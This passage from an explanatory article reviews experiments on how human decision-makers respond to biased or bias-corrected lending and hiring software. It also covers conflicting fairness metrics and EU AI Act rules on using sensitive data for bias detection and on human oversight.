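Since 2017, other researchers have run larger experiments on people who make decisions with biased or corrected software. Two of these, one on lending and hiring in Europe and one on hiring in the United States, examined questions close to the one Berendt and Preibusch asked in 2014, but neither was designed to compare hiding protected features with showing them.

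### Whether fair software leads to fair decisions

Most computer scientists first tried to make the algorithm itself fair, which requires a measure of fairness. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, a 2020 survey by Ntoutsi, Fafalios, Berendt and colleagues, counted more than 20 definitions of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires a program to give favourable predictions to protected and other groups at the same rate. Equalized odds requires its error rates to be similar for those groups.

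Researchers showed in 2017 that some of these requirements conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A would default on a loan, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in A and 20 in B as likely to default, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable applicants in A (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). The flags are equally accurate for both groups, yet a reliable applicant in A is four times as likely to be flagged. Specialists in educational testing had held much the same debate decades earlier. In the 2020 encyclopedia entry, Berendt called the search for the "right metric" futile and thought it more important to understand the larger context and how to change it.

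None of these measures accounts for the person who uses the program. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, included that person in a 2023 experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

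The researchers used the results to train two prediction programs for each task. The "generic" one used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" one left out gender and nationality. The team had tried more sophisticated corrections but could not protect both features at once, so it deleted them. Berendt calls this "stupid" hiding, because other features, such as income, may still indicate gender. Deleting the features also reduced accuracy. The fair lending program was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the generic one.

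In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some decided alone, and the others had advice from one of the programs. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. The screen listed each applicant's features, including gender and nationality, with the program's grade for each feature and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair program that relying on it would not.

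The professionals followed both programs equally often, but did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected who got jobs and loans. Without a program, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair program eliminated the advantage for women but did not reduce the bias over nationality. The generic program, which gave men and Germans better grades, led to discrimination against women and Italians.

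The result for gender agrees with the 2014 finding that removing protected features from the software's advice can improve decisions, even if users can still read those features in the applicant's description. The result for nationality shows a limit that the 2014 design could hardly reveal, because its participants had no stake in whom they chose. German and Italian professionals said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and a program that leaves out nationality doesn't correct a preference its users already have. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with a program as without one.

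In the American experiment, people followed the software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to favour one group over the other. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations indicated the candidates' race.

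Participants had no recommendations in the first round, then saw recommendations in three further rounds from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers had set. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time without recommendations, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. When the AI's bias was moderate, at levels the researchers took from tests of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Experience in hiring made no detectable difference.

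The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the experiments. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had their own opinions about these and money at stake. The American figures show how far biased advice can push a decision when little else distinguishes the candidates, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a personnel office.

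Both experiments support Berendt and Preibusch's 2017 argument that researchers need to test software together with its users. Researchers who inspected only the fair program would have seen that it ignored nationality, but they would have missed the bias that remained in the decisions.

### Whether seeing protected features helps people catch discrimination

The generic program in the European experiment resembled the exploratory tool of 2014. Its users could see how it graded gender and nationality, and they received a warning about discrimination. In 2014, people who saw the forbidden rules marked in red made better decisions than people who saw them unmarked. But the European professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one.

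An important difference is that the 2014 participants were given a clear ban, while the European professionals were given only a warning. Each task in 2014 also had a correct answer, whereas the professionals earned more by picking applicants who performed well. In interviews with 13 of the professionals afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the program.

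Disregarding the protected features was also harder than in 2014, when a participant could leave out a red bar and average the others. The generic program combined all features into an overall grade, so a professional who wanted to ignore gender had to work out a new grade from the remaining features. A bank that wants its staff to disregard a feature could at least show them the grade without it.

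The warning may have reduced discrimination among users of the generic program in the European experiment, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group used that program without the warning. The 2014 comparison is better evidence on this point because only the red marking differed.

The American participants could see the candidates' race, but they were not told that the AI was using it. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in a press release quoted by HR Dive, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Yet for high-status jobs, participants followed even the most biased recommendations about nine times out of ten. They may not have recognised the bias, because each participant saw that level of it only once, and two white candidates among the recommendations for one job could be a coincidence. Someone who reviewed the recommendations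 for a hundred jobs would notice the pattern. This fits Berendt and Preibusch's view that monitors benefit most from seeing protected features, but neither experiment gave participants a record of many decisions to inspect.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a kind of reminder by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Berendt and Preibusch had worried that reminding people of a protected feature might make them use it. Here the reminder seems to have reduced stereotyped choices, but that is not necessarily fairer. For instance, Asian candidates became less likely to be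 chosen for low-status jobs, though they were as well qualified as the white candidates. The comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

Explaining how a program works is another way of showing what it uses. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied an automated loan system and randomly varied how much participants learned about it. Some saw only which factors mattered, while others also saw how important each factor was or what change would have led to a different decision. The amount of information affected how well informed participants felt, and those who felt better informed considered the system more trustworthy. The study didn't test whether that trust was justified, and an explanation that increased a monitor's trust in a discriminatory program would be worse than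 no explanation.

People may also look at a feature without thinking about discrimination. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a program that helps American judges assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They asked whether it was fair to use each of ten features, such as neighbourhood safety or friends' criminal records, in bail decisions. In a pilot survey, participants mentioned a feature's relevance in 74% of their answers. In the main analysis, two other considerations, whether a feature worsens disparities between groups and whether it results from membership of a group, did not significantly help predict people's judgements.

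None of the ten features was protected, but several could act as proxies for race or class. A user who sees "lives in an unsafe neighbourhood" may ask whether it predicts crime without considering who lives there. To reveal indirect discrimination, an exploratory tool would therefore have to show how a feature affects each group, as well as marking protected features in red.

The survey also supports Berendt and Preibusch's hope that exploring data can inform public debate. Participants disagreed about many features, mostly because they disagreed about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime. When they assessed a feature's properties the same way, they tended to agree on whether using it was fair. Better data could settle some of these factual disagreements.

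Berendt's entry describes newer methods that automate part of the exploration by searching data for disadvantaged groups that nobody has named in advance, such as people with a particular combination of features. These methods could find a pattern like the one affecting working mothers, but they do not determine which patterns matter. Decision rules exist to distinguish between people, so a thorough search will always find some group that does worse. Berendt mentions a prediction model that gave worse outcomes to people who had shopped for guitars. They are not a protected group and may not overlap much with one, but some people would still consider the outcome discriminatory. Berendt wants data scientists to build interactive tools that help people detect such cases and reason about them, alongside methods that correct bias automatically.

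### Whether organisations must keep protected data

As Berendt and Preibusch pointed out in 2014, the surest way to hide a feature from a clerk also hides it from an auditor, who may then miss indirect discrimination. Ntoutsi and colleagues give the example of a minority whose members prefer red cars. If aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, an insurer may charge more to insure them, and careful drivers from the minority will pay higher premiums because of other people's accidents. An insurer that keeps no data on minority membership can't detect this. The Joint Research Centre likewise found the remaining nationality bias only because it knew each applicant's nationality.

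European data protection law makes this dilemma harder by restricting the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. None of the four protected features in the 2014 experiment is in this category. A bank may therefore find it easier to check for discrimination against women than against an ethnic minority.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them) to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, explains in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

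In July 2026 the EU extended this exception through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments to the Act. The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) and systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys its credit software can thus check for ethnic bias itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as a reason that bias can also result from what deployers do, so checking the developer's product is not enough. Berendt and Preibusch made a similar argument in 2017.

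Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which contains the extended exception, sets strict conditions. The organisation must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Only authorised people may access the sensitive data, and the organisation must document their access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

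These conditions allow the arrangement that Berendt and Preibusch suggested, in which an auditor sees features hidden from the clerk. They are less helpful to monitors outside the organisation, because Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data. An anti-discrimination agency would need a different legal basis to examine it. Deleting the data also makes it harder to re-examine old decisions when people recognise a new form of discrimination. The article states that deployers are not obliged to look for bias, so a bank that doesn't want to find any can choose not to collect the data.

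The Act's other safeguard is human oversight, which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems in order to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act explicitly mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But in the European experiment, professionals reviewed a program's advice much as the Act envisages, and those with the generic program still discriminated against women. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

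*Better together* connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A reviewer who is no less biased than the software may still be able to listen to an applicant's explanation. But a bank that wants to know whether its reviewers reduce discrimination has to compare their decisions across groups, which again requires protected data.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Lawmakers let the exception for sensitive data apply sooner so that providers could correct bias before the other rules apply. As of December 2026, European banks may therefore use sensitive data to test their credit software for bias, but the Act's human oversight requirement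 does not yet apply to that software.

### The influence of Berendt and Preibusch's articles

These later experiments seem to have reached similar questions independently. Gaudeul and colleagues cite neither the 2014 nor the 2017 article, and Wilson and colleagues mention neither in their review of earlier research. The EU justifies the exception for sensitive data by the public interest in detecting bias, without referring to any particular research. Independent results are stronger evidence than results from a single school that the human decision-maker matters, but there is little reason to credit Berendt and Preibusch with the change in focus.

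The articles' influence is easiest to trace in Berendt's later work. The encyclopedia entry cites the 2014 article when discussing how legal concepts differ from computer scientists' use of the same terms, and cites both articles to support the claim that a user interface can contribute to discrimination. The entry also calls for interactive tools, continuing the exploratory approach, but does not cite the 2014 experiment as evidence that such tools work.
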